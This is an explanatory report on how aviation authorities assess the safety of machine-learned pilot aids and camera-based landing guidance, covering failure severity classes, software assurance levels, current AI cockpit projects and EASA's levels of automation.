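# AI pilot support and camera-based landing aids in aircraft: how they are shown to be safe

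## How is an aircraft system shown to be safe?

AI pilot support is software, trained on data, that helps a pilot who stays on board and in command. Some of these functions use camera images to find the runway ahead and estimate the aircraft's position relative to it, or to help a crew keep to a taxiway. Others look for nearby traffic, or compare airports when a flight has to divert. Before such a function can become part of an aircraft's approved equipment, it needs certification, an aviation authority's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence. In the industry, assurance means the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use.

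The process for showing that an aircraft system is safe is decades older than machine learning in the cockpit. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. That is hard to do for a trained network. The FAA still wants AI to go through the existing process, with new methods only where the old ones prove inadequate. Guidance to the runway is a useful example because radio receivers have provided it for generations and camera systems can now provide it too.

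### Instrument approaches and autoland

Pilots who cannot see the runway fly an instrument approach, a published path that they follow on their displays. The classic aid is the instrument landing system (ILS). Antennas on the ground transmit radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the correct descent angle, and a receiver on board works out how far the aircraft has strayed from either. Satellite navigation supports a similar approach, known as LPV. Its sensitivity nearly matches that of an ILS, which the FAA says was deliberate, so that a pilot's skill on one would carry over to the other.

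On an instrument approach, a pilot who reaches the decision height must climb away unless the runway or its lights are in view. Under the definition used by DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, the pilot must see them long enough to assess the aircraft's position and how that position is changing relative to the desired path. Category I approaches have a decision height of 200 feet (about 60 metres) or more. Categories II and III go lower, and some Category III landings have no decision height. Older texts divide Category III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, but the FAA dropped these labels in 2011, according to AIN's *Draft AC Reflects Changes to IFR Approaches* (2026).

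In the lowest visibility, crews commonly use autoland, in which the autopilot flies the approach and touchdown. It follows the ILS beams and, close to the ground, raises the nose to soften the landing (the flare). The FAA (1968) already had criteria for such systems, and most of those in service today contain no machine learning. These systems are accurate. The Civil Aviation Authority of Kosovo's *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), on which crews mark where the wheels touched, shows a touchdown zone from roughly 300 to 750 metres down the runway and about 8 metres either side of the centreline.

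The more capable installations are "fail-operational", meaning that if one part fails, the rest can still complete the approach, flare and landing. The FAA (1999) uses an alert height for these installations. The crew abandons the approach if a redundant part fails above that height, but the landing can continue on the parts that still work if the failure happens below it.

### Listing and grading what can go wrong

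The safety process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the project, often before anyone has decided how to build each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. Each answer is a failure condition, meaning a state of a system, such as lost or wrong guidance. Engineers classify each condition by the worst effect it can have on the aircraft and the people aboard, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew could realistically do about it.

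A complicated system can have a short list of potential failures. The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the example of a windshear predictor. Its software may be intricate, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of any prediction. Similarly, runway guidance can disappear or be misleading, meaning that it is wrong but looks valid.

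The binding American rule for large aeroplanes is the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which has been in force since 26 September 2024 and is largely in line with EASA's. It requires failure conditions with worse effects to be rarer. The table below lists the rule's classes with the FAA's guideline probabilities and, in the last column, the matching assurance levels, which are discussed later.

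| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly thinner margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
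| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

10⁻⁵ means one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours, averaged over the fleet. The permitted probability is a hundred times smaller at each step in severity from minor to catastrophic.

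### Lost guidance and misleading guidance

The severity of a runway guidance failure depends first on how the guidance fails. The FAA's guidance for light aeroplanes, *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), includes sample grades for small single-engine aircraft. It grades the loss of displayed steering commands on a Category I approach as minor, and misleading commands as major. A pilot notices when the commands disappear and turns to the other instruments, but may follow misleading commands for a time.

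For other functions in the same list, misleading information is also rated as more severe than loss. Losing all altitude information is rated hazardous, while a misleading altitude is rated catastrophic. For terrain warning equipment, the FAA allows loss at up to 10⁻³ per flight hour but undetected misleading information at only up to 10⁻⁴. Some functions have the same rating for both failures. In cloud, a pilot cannot keep the wings level without some indication of attitude, so losing that indication is rated catastrophic, as is a false one. A weather display used only for long-range planning is rated minor in either case.

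The severity of a failure also depends on what acts on the system's output. In the FAA's samples, an autopilot malfunction is major if the autopilot moves one axis with limited authority, hazardous if it moves several axes with limited authority, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. The severity of wrong runway guidance therefore depends on the operation it is used for. A pilot who follows wrong guidance while flying a Category I approach by hand has a decent chance of seeing, on looking up at 200 feet, that the aircraft is off to one side. If an autopilot follows the same wrong guidance to the ground in fog, nobody may notice until impact, so an engineer would have to start by assuming that the failure is catastrophic.

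Conventional guidance can also be wrong. Radio beams bend, and Flying's *LPV—Precision or not?* lists false glideslopes among the known weaknesses of the ILS. Ground traffic passing too close to the transmitter can also disturb the signal just before an aircraft lands. The hobbyist site Fly Away Simulation warns of this for practice autolands in good weather, when the usual signal protection may not be active.

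The usual remedy for wrong guidance is to detect it and remove it from the display. Two receivers run side by side and a monitor compares them. If they disagree, the display goes blank and a warning appears, so the crew can respond. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on that response only after checking that the indication appears in all the relevant conditions, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It does not accept a numerical probability of pilot error in this calculation, because it considers such figures infeasible at present. A misleading output by definition comes with no indication, so the manufacturer cannot meet the first condition unless an independent cue reveals the error.

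### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic failures dates from the Concorde programme of the 1960s, and the FAA sets out how the British authority arrived at it. Severe accidents were then happening about once per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of them stemmed from the aircraft's systems, which made the target for all system causes together 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there would be no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

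10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Light aeroplanes have less strict limits than airliners because the same calculation starts from a worse accident record. For single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds (2,700 kilograms), the FAA started with one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility, again attributed a tenth of these to systems, and assumed ten catastrophic conditions instead of a hundred. This gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each condition, a thousand times higher than for an airliner. Heavier and more complex light aircraft must meet 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸, and commuter aeroplanes 10⁻⁹. The current American rule for light aeroplanes, the FAA's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, still requires more severe failures to be less likely, but the numbers are now only in the guidance.

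The one-in-a-billion figure is a convention with a rough historical basis. The FAA does not treat it as a forecast of accident rates, and meeting it in a calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A separate rule says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two receivers that share a power supply or a design mistake might therefore not count as redundant.

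Two details of the calculation are especially important for landing equipment. The FAA requires a failure condition that matters only during landing to meet the limit per flight, whatever the flight's length. A manufacturer therefore cannot spread the risk of a few minutes' approach over a ten-hour flight, which would make the hourly figure look ten times better. If the aeroplane's approval covers Category III weather, the calculation also normally treats that weather as certain, so the manufacturer cannot argue that fog is rare.

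To get from parts to a probability, engineers draw a fault tree. It starts from the failure condition, say "misleading guidance below decision height", and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it. A complementary analysis runs upwards from each part and asks what its failure would do. Silent failures need special care. Suppose that the monitor comparing the two receivers has itself stopped working and nobody has noticed. In the FAA's simplest example of such a pair, the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1000 at any given time, so the second failure, the one that completes the catastrophe, must occur no more than about once in a million hours:

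1/1000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

The 2024 rule accepts pairs like this only where the manufacturer shows that further protection is impractical.

How much work an applicant must do depends on the severity of the failure condition. For a minor condition, a review of the design and its installation is usually enough. A major condition may need no calculation if the equipment is similar to equipment with a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis that uses both calculation and engineering judgement. Where the effects are uncertain, they normally also need tests on the ground, in a simulator or in flight. The applicant then submits the analyses with a statement of compliance, and the authority decides whether the system complies.

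### Assurance levels and the software standard

Fault trees suit parts that wear out or break at random. A software error, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first flight and appears whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers once caught design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple equipment. But the FAA accepts that complex equipment has too many possible states to test or even list, so the applicant instead offers evidence of disciplined development, in proportion to the harm an error could do.

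The assurance level (DAL) expresses that proportion as a grade from A, the most demanding, to E. It sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function or its software, according to how severe a failure would be. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) describes the sequence in which several industry standards divide up the work. ARP4761 supplies the methods of safety assessment, including the hazard assessment and the fault tree. ARP4754 governs the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it to turn the assessment results into requirements, choose an architecture with enough redundancy and monitoring, and assign the assurance levels. DO-178C then covers software, and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware.

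Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, a display might be required to remove the steering cue within half a second of the receiver's signal becoming invalid. Developers break this into detailed software requirements that specify how often to check the signal, how long to wait, and what to send to the display. They write code for each one, and derive the tests from the requirements so that they check what the software should do, not just what the programmer wrote. Developers then link the original requirement to the detailed ones, and those to their code and tests. These links make it easy to find requirements that lack code or tests, and code that no requirement calls for.

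The team also measures which parts of the code the tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision in the code, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. At the higher levels, people other than the author must do more of the checks.

None of this yields a failure rate. "Level A" means that a team did certain work and that others checked it. Nobody has watched the software run for a billion hours, which would take a single unit about 114,000 years. The table for large aeroplanes can be confusing because it puts level A in the same row as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The FAA's table for light aeroplanes shows that the levels don't measure failure rates, since it lists level C for a primary system beside 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, depending on the aircraft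 and the severity.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each step multiplies input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer of steps. A network that processes images may have millions of weights, and programmers do not choose them.

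Training sets the network's weights, which start out more or less arbitrary. The training data for a runway finder are images of runways, taken on many approaches, each paired with the right answer, such as the positions of the runway's four corners. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the later use of the trained network on new images. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that training takes place on the ground, usually on powerful computers, while inference has to fit the modest processors on board. The FAA calls AI "learned" if its weights stay fixed after training and "learning" if it keeps adapting in operation.

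Suppose a camera in the nose delivers a black-and-white image 500 pixels wide and 400 high. A neural network takes the 200,000 brightness values and outputs eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each corner of the runway. Hand-written geometry code then converts the corners into a pose, the position and orientation of the aircraft relative to the runway. The network and the processing directly around it form the machine-learned component, the part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. With fixed weights, this component always gives the same output for the same input, but the individual weights do not trace back to written requirements, so DO-178C does not fit it as it stands.

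The same network still outputs eight numbers when it receives an image of solid cloud. An ILS receiver normally raises a warning flag when it loses its beam, but a network of this kind gives no warning unless the designers add a separate check. Without that check, its output for an image with no runway is misleading.

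## Which AI functions help pilots today, and which have been approved?

No aviation authority appears to have certified a machine-learned function for a civil cockpit by late 2026. Two projects have come closest. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, has agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes is safe enough for assurance level D. Daedalean, a Swiss company, and Avidyne, an American maker of cockpit displays, have been seeking approval at level C since 2021 for a camera system that detects other aircraft.

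The evidence that no AI function has been certified is stronger for 2025 than for 2026. *Daedalean PilotEye*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA in October 2025, reported that no safety-critical AI had a civil aviation certificate. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, still listed assistance to aircrew among the uses of AI that the industry is exploring. A first approval would be big news, and neither the two authorities nor any manufacturer seems to have announced one. A function whose failure would have little effect on safety could have been approved with less notice.

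Some AI functions detect things outside the aircraft, such as traffic, a runway or a power line. Others give advice, for example on where to divert. A few move the controls while a pilot supervises.

| System | What it produces | Who or what acts on it | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PilotEye (Daedalean and Avidyne) | Positions of nearby aircraft, drones and birds | Pilot | Flight-tested; applied for approval in 2021, no certificate announced |
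| Recommended Cruise Level (Collins) | A suggested altitude | Pilot | FAA has accepted the method for showing compliance |
| FOR-DEC AI (Kairós) | A comparison of options | Pilot | Demonstrated |
| Airbus and Mistral AI | Help with documents and pilot assistance | Staff and pilots | Announced |
| DragonFly (Airbus) | A diversion route, landing guidance, taxi alerts | Autopilot and pilot | Flight-tested |
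| Merlin Pilot (Merlin) | Commands to the controls | The aircraft, under supervision | In development; no product approval announced |

### Traffic detection and other camera functions

In good weather, pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Many aircraft help by broadcasting their position over a radio system called ADS-B, but birds and some gliders, balloons and drones do not. PilotEye is a camera system meant to detect these for pilots of light aircraft. Aerospace Testing International describes one forward camera covering 60 degrees and two side cameras covering 80 degrees each, for a total of 220 degrees. Neural networks pick out objects in the images, sometimes from only a few pixels. The system combines these detections with ADS-B data and shows the result on Avidyne's cockpit display, and the pilot decides whether to turn.

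Daedalean needed many images of objects that rarely come close to an aircraft. According to AIN's *Daedalean's AI and Sensor Tech Set to Boost Aircraft Situational Awareness* (2025), the company put cameras in a glider and entered it in a gliding competition, then did the same at a balloon competition. A team in Riga added simulated data. The neural network's weights stay fixed in flight and can be updated only during maintenance on the ground. AOPA reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain but performs worse as visibility falls, so Daedalean is working on infrared cameras.

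Daedalean advertises the technology as more attentive and reliable than human vision. Judging that claim requires knowing how often the system misses an aircraft, at what range, and how often it raises a false alarm. A miss is harder to notice than a false alarm because the display is empty both when the sky is clear and when the network has overlooked a glider. A miss is therefore a misleading output. The planned level C corresponds to a major failure condition, which seems reasonable as long as the pilot keeps looking outside.

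PilotEye needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to existing aircraft types. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied for one in December 2021, with the FAA leading and EASA reviewing the project in parallel. Daedalean says the two authorities issued papers in April 2022 on how they would handle the neural network. The company's roadmap from that period scheduled certification for 2023.

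The target date then slipped repeatedly. In February 2024, a Daedalean representative told AIN (2024) that the company was aiming for the end of that year or early 2025. In November, AIN (2024) reported that EASA approval appeared on track for the end of the year. By the following summer, the target was the end of 2025, according to AIN's company-sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) and an interview with Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). That date also passed without an announced certificate.

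Missing rules probably explain only part of the delay. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, quoted EASA's AI programme manager as saying that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system, one that assists a human, in 2025. The unfinished audits probably explain more. Authorities normally review airborne software in four stages: the plans, the development, the verification and the finished result. PilotEye had passed two by mid-2025, and the third was due to begin that summer. The authorities had therefore not yet reviewed the verification evidence, and verification is the stage where a trained network is hardest to judge by the usual methods.

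In January 2026 Destinus (2026), a European maker of military drones and cruise missiles, announced that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million). Destinus says that civil work will continue, but it put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. The announcement also describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" without naming a certificate, an authority or an aircraft. AOPA had reported a few months earlier that two of four audits were complete, so the word "certified" is weak evidence of an approval. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, September 2026) includes PilotEye among the products that companies are bringing to general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying.

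Daedalean has also applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, again at level C. The company's other camera functions are less advanced. One detects power lines and masts, and Daedalean reports ranges of several hundred metres in test flights. Another would warn of vehicles, animals or people on a runway, which would be useful at the many airports without a control tower. Daedalean has also flown a visual landing system, which gives camera-based guidance to the runway. The cockpit examples in Waller's EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, are traffic detection, landing and runway incursions, all based on computer vision.

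### Advice on altitude, diversions and procedures

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for the flight, using a compact neural network in place of a calculation that would need much more computing power. Collins deliberately chose an easy case, since the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the low stakes let Collins and the FAA concentrate on the evidence needed for a neural network.

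Collins first sent the FAA a paper covering the network's design, training data, training procedure, test results and operational design domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved "issue paper" that applies to several of its equipment standards. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, it was not treated more leniently.

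This agreement is the most concrete regulatory result so far for a machine-learned cockpit function, but it settles how to show compliance and does not certify a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, name no aircraft or approved unit that carries the function. The agreement is also little guide to harder cases, because a cruise altitude is a single number that a pilot usually has time to compare with the flight plan at that stage of flight.

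Other advisory functions deal with information that crews now read or listen to. EASA's worked examples include an aid that suggests radio frequencies (AIN, 2024). Collins's main near-term projects are automated checklists and transcribed clearances, according to AIN's *Collins Maps Automation Push for Flight Deck, ATC* (2026). A clearance is an air traffic controller's permission to follow a certain route or altitude, usually spoken over a noisy radio. A transcript would let the crew check what they heard, but a wrong digit in it could persuade them that they had misheard a clearance they had heard correctly.

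Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI is designed to help pilots make decisions such as whether and where to divert. It is named after a method many crews already learn: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the system organises operational information, compares the options and shows what remains uncertain. Kairós says the pilot makes the decision and can trace the software's reasoning.

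FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA AI Days, the agency's September 2026 conference in Cologne. Attendees voted for the winners. Reaching the final shows that EASA found the idea worth discussing, but it does not require the safety evidence needed for certification.

An app on a private pilot's own tablet can give advice without certification, because it is not part of the aircraft's approved equipment. *Safer Solo Skies*, from the American non-profit MITRE, describes the organisation's Digital Copilot research project, which aims to help people who fly alone. Digital Copilot responds to spoken commands, looks up information and reads out the answer, and issues alerts based on what the pilot seems to be trying to do. Even without certified AI, then, pilots can use AI that no authority has checked to the standard for installed equipment.

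### Control under supervision

Daedalean and the equipment maker Moog have tried steering a Bell OH-58 helicopter with camera-based navigation. The system calculated the helicopter's position from features on the ground and passed it to the flight management system, which steered through the autopilot. Gouverneur told Scerri that the helicopter flew a closed circuit of 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) without a satellite signal. The flight shows that the connection works, but one circuit is very little evidence of how often the position would be wrong over other terrain or in other weather.

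The assurance level rises with this change of use. Daedalean's old roadmap put landing guidance at level C as an aid to the pilot, but at level B for direct control of the aircraft in an emergency landing. The target for level B was 2024, and the company missed that date too. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first not accept machine-learned components at level A or B, so the level B plan now also conflicts with EASA policy.

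Airbus has tested similar ideas on a large airliner. In January 2023 its subsidiary Airbus UpNext announced that it had begun testing DragonFly on an A350-1000 test aircraft. If the crew could no longer fly, DragonFly would choose a diversion airport and plan a route around terrain, weather and restricted airspace. For landing, it combined sensors with computer vision. On the ground, it gave the crew spoken warnings of obstacles and helped them control speed and follow the taxi route. A later project, Optimate, focused on automated taxiing and used an electric truck with sensors and a mock cockpit for early tests. Both projects are demonstrators, and Airbus does not sell either as approved equipment.

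Merlin, a company in Boston, is developing Merlin Pilot, which takes in aircraft sensor data and spoken instructions from air traffic control, and sends commands to the controls. Siff describes the system's first role in general aviation as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight to follow. Merlin's nearest-term customers are military. GE Aerospace, a Merlin partner, says the company has an agreement with the US Air Force to put its system on the KC-135 refuelling aircraft as a first step toward flight without a crew.

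Merlin obtained a design organisation certificate from New Zealand's civil aviation authority in August 2026, according to AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026). The certificate covers the company and its procedures and lets it approve some design work internally, but Merlin Pilot itself still needs approval. Merlin is still pursuing FAA certification, according to the news digest Ground News.

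Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN in a story carried by KEYT that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many accidents Merlin Pilot would prevent, because it leaves out the flights that pilots save after a technical failure and any new accidents the software might cause. In the same story, Stanford researcher Mykel Kochenderfer said that cockpits already contain a lot of automation, but with a narrowly defined scope.

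An authority can approve a highly automated system if its scope is narrow enough. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA certified Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that a passenger can activate, for another light aircraft. Garmin built Autoland as conventional automation, so its approval sets no precedent for trained neural networks.

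### What language models add

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on the text so far. It can answer questions in ordinary language, including ones its designers never anticipated. A pilot could ask which of three airports has a runway long enough to land on with a failed hydraulic system, instead of searching a manual for the relevant table. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, initially for documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*), but the work has only been announced so far.

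The same flexibility makes a language model hard to test. If each piece of text comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible answers 100 pieces long is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A runway finder that gives eight coordinates has far too many possible outputs to list, as does a system that writes text. But engineers can measure a coordinate error in pixels, set a limit and calculate how often the network exceeds it. Text has no equivalent measure of error. "Descend below 3,000 feet" and "do not descend below 3,000 feet" differ by two words and mean opposite things, while two correct answers may share hardly any wording. A wrong answer that reads fluently is also a misleading output.

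Designers can make a model easier to check by restricting its output. It might only choose among the aircraft's approved checklists, or find the relevant page of a manual and display it unchanged. Because the output then comes from a fixed set, testers can count how often the model picks the wrong item. The crew can also see which page they are reading. The remaining risk is that the page doesn't apply to their situation.

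Draft rules do not yet offer language models a route into certified equipment. EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The first version of the industry's planned standard for machine learning will cover only models with frozen weights trained by supervised learning, The Air Current reports. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, like the runway images. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of unlabelled text, so they would fall outside that standard even with frozen weights.

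AI is easier to introduce for work on documents, because someone can check the result before relying on it. EASA's September paper applies this reasoning to AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for the task, if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it. If they do verify it that way, the tool may not need qualification. An engineer on the ground can check an answer against the manual, but a crew dealing with a failure during an approach may have no time to do so, and would then be relying on an unchecked answer.

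The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, also wants a firm limit. It accepts AI as a support for analysis but wants humans to keep sole authority over decisions. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. An assistant that only answers questions formally stays within that limit, but a crew with little time may do whatever it suggests.

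## Where does assistance end and autonomy begin?

The same trained network can show a pilot where the runway is or steer the aircraft towards it. EASA classifies such uses by how much of the work and authority stays with a human. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, set out three levels: assistance to a human (Level 1), human-AI teaming under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). When EASA described the scheme to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it included a Level 0 for AI that works in the background. The levels are not yet binding, but EASA already uses its concept papers in certification projects.

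### EASA's levels and the tests behind them

The scheme builds on a model of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. On an approach, a camera takes an image, software works out that the aircraft is left of the centreline, the pilot or the software decides whether to correct the path or climb away, and the controls move. A designer can automate any of these stages. The examples for Levels 1A to 3A in the table come from EASA.

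| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no user and no link to a decision | Unaffected | Sorting sensor data that no pilot sees |
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for the user | Full | Runway guidance on a display |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency |
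| 2A | Carries out actions, and may select them, under the user's direction | Full | Automatic taxiing |
| 2B | Selects and carries out some actions independently, and shares tasks flexibly with the user | Partial | A "virtual co-pilot" |
| 3A | Selects and carries out actions, while a human can step in after an alert | Limited | A drone in a fleet with one supervisor |
| 3B | Selects and carries out actions with no human involved | None | A drone that nobody supervises |

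Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. If the software advises the pilot at decision height to land or climb away, it is Level 1B. If it continues the landing by itself and the pilot can still overrule it, it is Level 2A. A system can also be Level 2A without choosing anything, for example if it configures the aircraft after the pilot decides to prepare for landing.

This test is less clear than it looks. EASA's radio aid recognises a frequency in the controller's speech and offers it to the pilot. EASA keeps the aid at Level 1B even if the software tunes the radio once the pilot accepts. It is hard to see why this counts as assistance when configuring the aircraft with the pilot's approval counts as teaming. In the concept paper's overview, the user carries out every action at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action at that level. A wrong frequency is usually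 less dangerous than a wrong flap setting, but severity is not supposed to affect the level.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who holds authority and who stays accountable. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 2A, the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the software makes some decisions relatively independently, but the pilot can still intervene in every action. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the software manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude. The designers of a 2A system fix this division of tasks in advance, whereas at 2B it can change during the flight. The pilot stays accountable at both levels. A Level 3 system has full authority, and the human at 3A can override it only when safety requires it.

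An applicant must give the whole system the highest level that any of its functions reaches, so the level stays the same in flight even if the pilot switches off the more advanced functions. An applicant who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one. Only systems that contain machine learning receive a level, so a conventional autopilot has none, however much of the flight it handles.

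The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that extends it to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

### A tool or a teammate?

The FAA's AI roadmap has no comparable levels. Instead, it follows the principle of treating AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human. The Air Current singled out this emphasis when the roadmap appeared in July 2024.

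The FAA is worried that people who talk about software as a colleague may start to think it can be responsible for part of the flight. In the FAA's view, AI can perform autopilot functions and even have some control authority, but it cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, the methods by which crew members share information and check each other's work. When automation takes over a task, responsibility for that task moves from the pilot to the system's designer.

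The FAA also expects personification to mislead pilots about how software fails. A human copilot who is struggling will often hesitate or ask a question. A neural network may give a wrong answer exactly as it gives a right one, so a pilot who expects those signs may get no warning.

EASA illustrates Level 2B with Proxima, a hypothetical virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. A task force of EASA's scientific committee invented it because, in 2024, the agency knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research. In the scenario, the autopilot fails during a descent into Frankfurt and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima can enter the route, talk to air traffic control, extend the landing gear and manage failures. It also monitors the pilot through cameras and other sensors for signs of overload or incapacitation. EASA lists argument and negotiation among its conversational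 abilities, whereas the FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with such a system.

Part of this disagreement is about vocabulary. EASA acknowledges that an AI system has only a representation of the situation, not situation awareness, and says it uses the human term for ease of reading. But the wording matters if a manufacturer argues that a virtual co-pilot can replace a real one. Under the FAA's principle, the manufacturer would have to show that one pilot with automation can safely do the work of two pilots, without treating the software as a crew member.

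### Why regulators care where the line is

Accountability is one reason the line between assistance and autonomy matters. EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 leave today's arrangements for accountability unchanged, because a human still answers for the operation. It expects Level 3 to need separate treatment, because an accident may result from a decision that nobody on board made.

The line also affects how much protection a manufacturer can attribute to the pilot. Because the FAA accepts no numerical probability of pilot error, this credit enters the analysis mainly through the severity grade. If wrong runway guidance goes from major, with a pilot flying by hand, to catastrophic, with the system landing in fog, the guideline limit for a large aeroplane falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour:

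10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 10,000.

The manufacturer then has to show that the failure is ten thousand times rarer, although the camera and the network are the same.

Pilots also need different training at each level. A pilot using a display must learn what the symbols mean and when to distrust them. If the system also acts, the pilot must learn to recognise its modes and malfunctions as well, and to take over partway through a manoeuvre. EASA expects Level 2B to affect the rules for flight operations more than Levels 1 and 2A do, particularly on procedures and task sharing. Level 3A would require a deeper review of crew requirements.

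The number of pilots may change too. EASA's taxiing example assumes the usual crew of two, while Proxima assumes one. Reducing the crew removes a person who might have noticed a mistake. EASA has had researchers study crew reduction separately.

### Runway guidance, taxiing and urgent advice

Daedalean's visual landing system shows how a change in the display could change a system's level. EASA's example uses a forward-looking camera in good daytime weather. The display shows the pilot a magnified view of the runway, with the detected corners marked, and the aircraft's deviation from the desired path. EASA puts this at Level 1A because the system provides information without suggesting what to do. If the display showed an instruction to turn left, Level 1B would seem a better fit.

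EASA says that feeding the same deviations to an autopilot would probably raise the system to Level 2 or higher. But under its rules, applicants should leave out tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, such as a conventional autopilot. On a narrow reading, the system would stay at Level 1 because the machine-learned part still only supplies information. EASA's handling of the example suggests a broader reading, in which the level depends on what the combined system does for the pilot. The broader reading makes more sense, because otherwise a manufacturer could keep almost any system at Level 1 by writing the last step as ordinary software.

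Automatic taxiing is harder to classify. EASA describes an experimental system from its research partnership with Boeing. The system listens to the controller's taxi clearance, reads it back over the radio and plans a route. Once the crew confirms the route and activates the system, it controls the thrust, steering and brakes. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and stops for them, follows them or goes around them. Boeing plans to add cameras to identify them. The crew monitors the system and can disconnect it at any time.

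The system in the example is classified as Level 2A, even though it reads the clearance back without waiting for the crew's approval. The pilots therefore give up a little authority, which is a feature of Level 2B. The justification given is that a system should get the level it most closely resembles, even if it has one or two features of a higher level. This is hard to reconcile with EASA's instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt.

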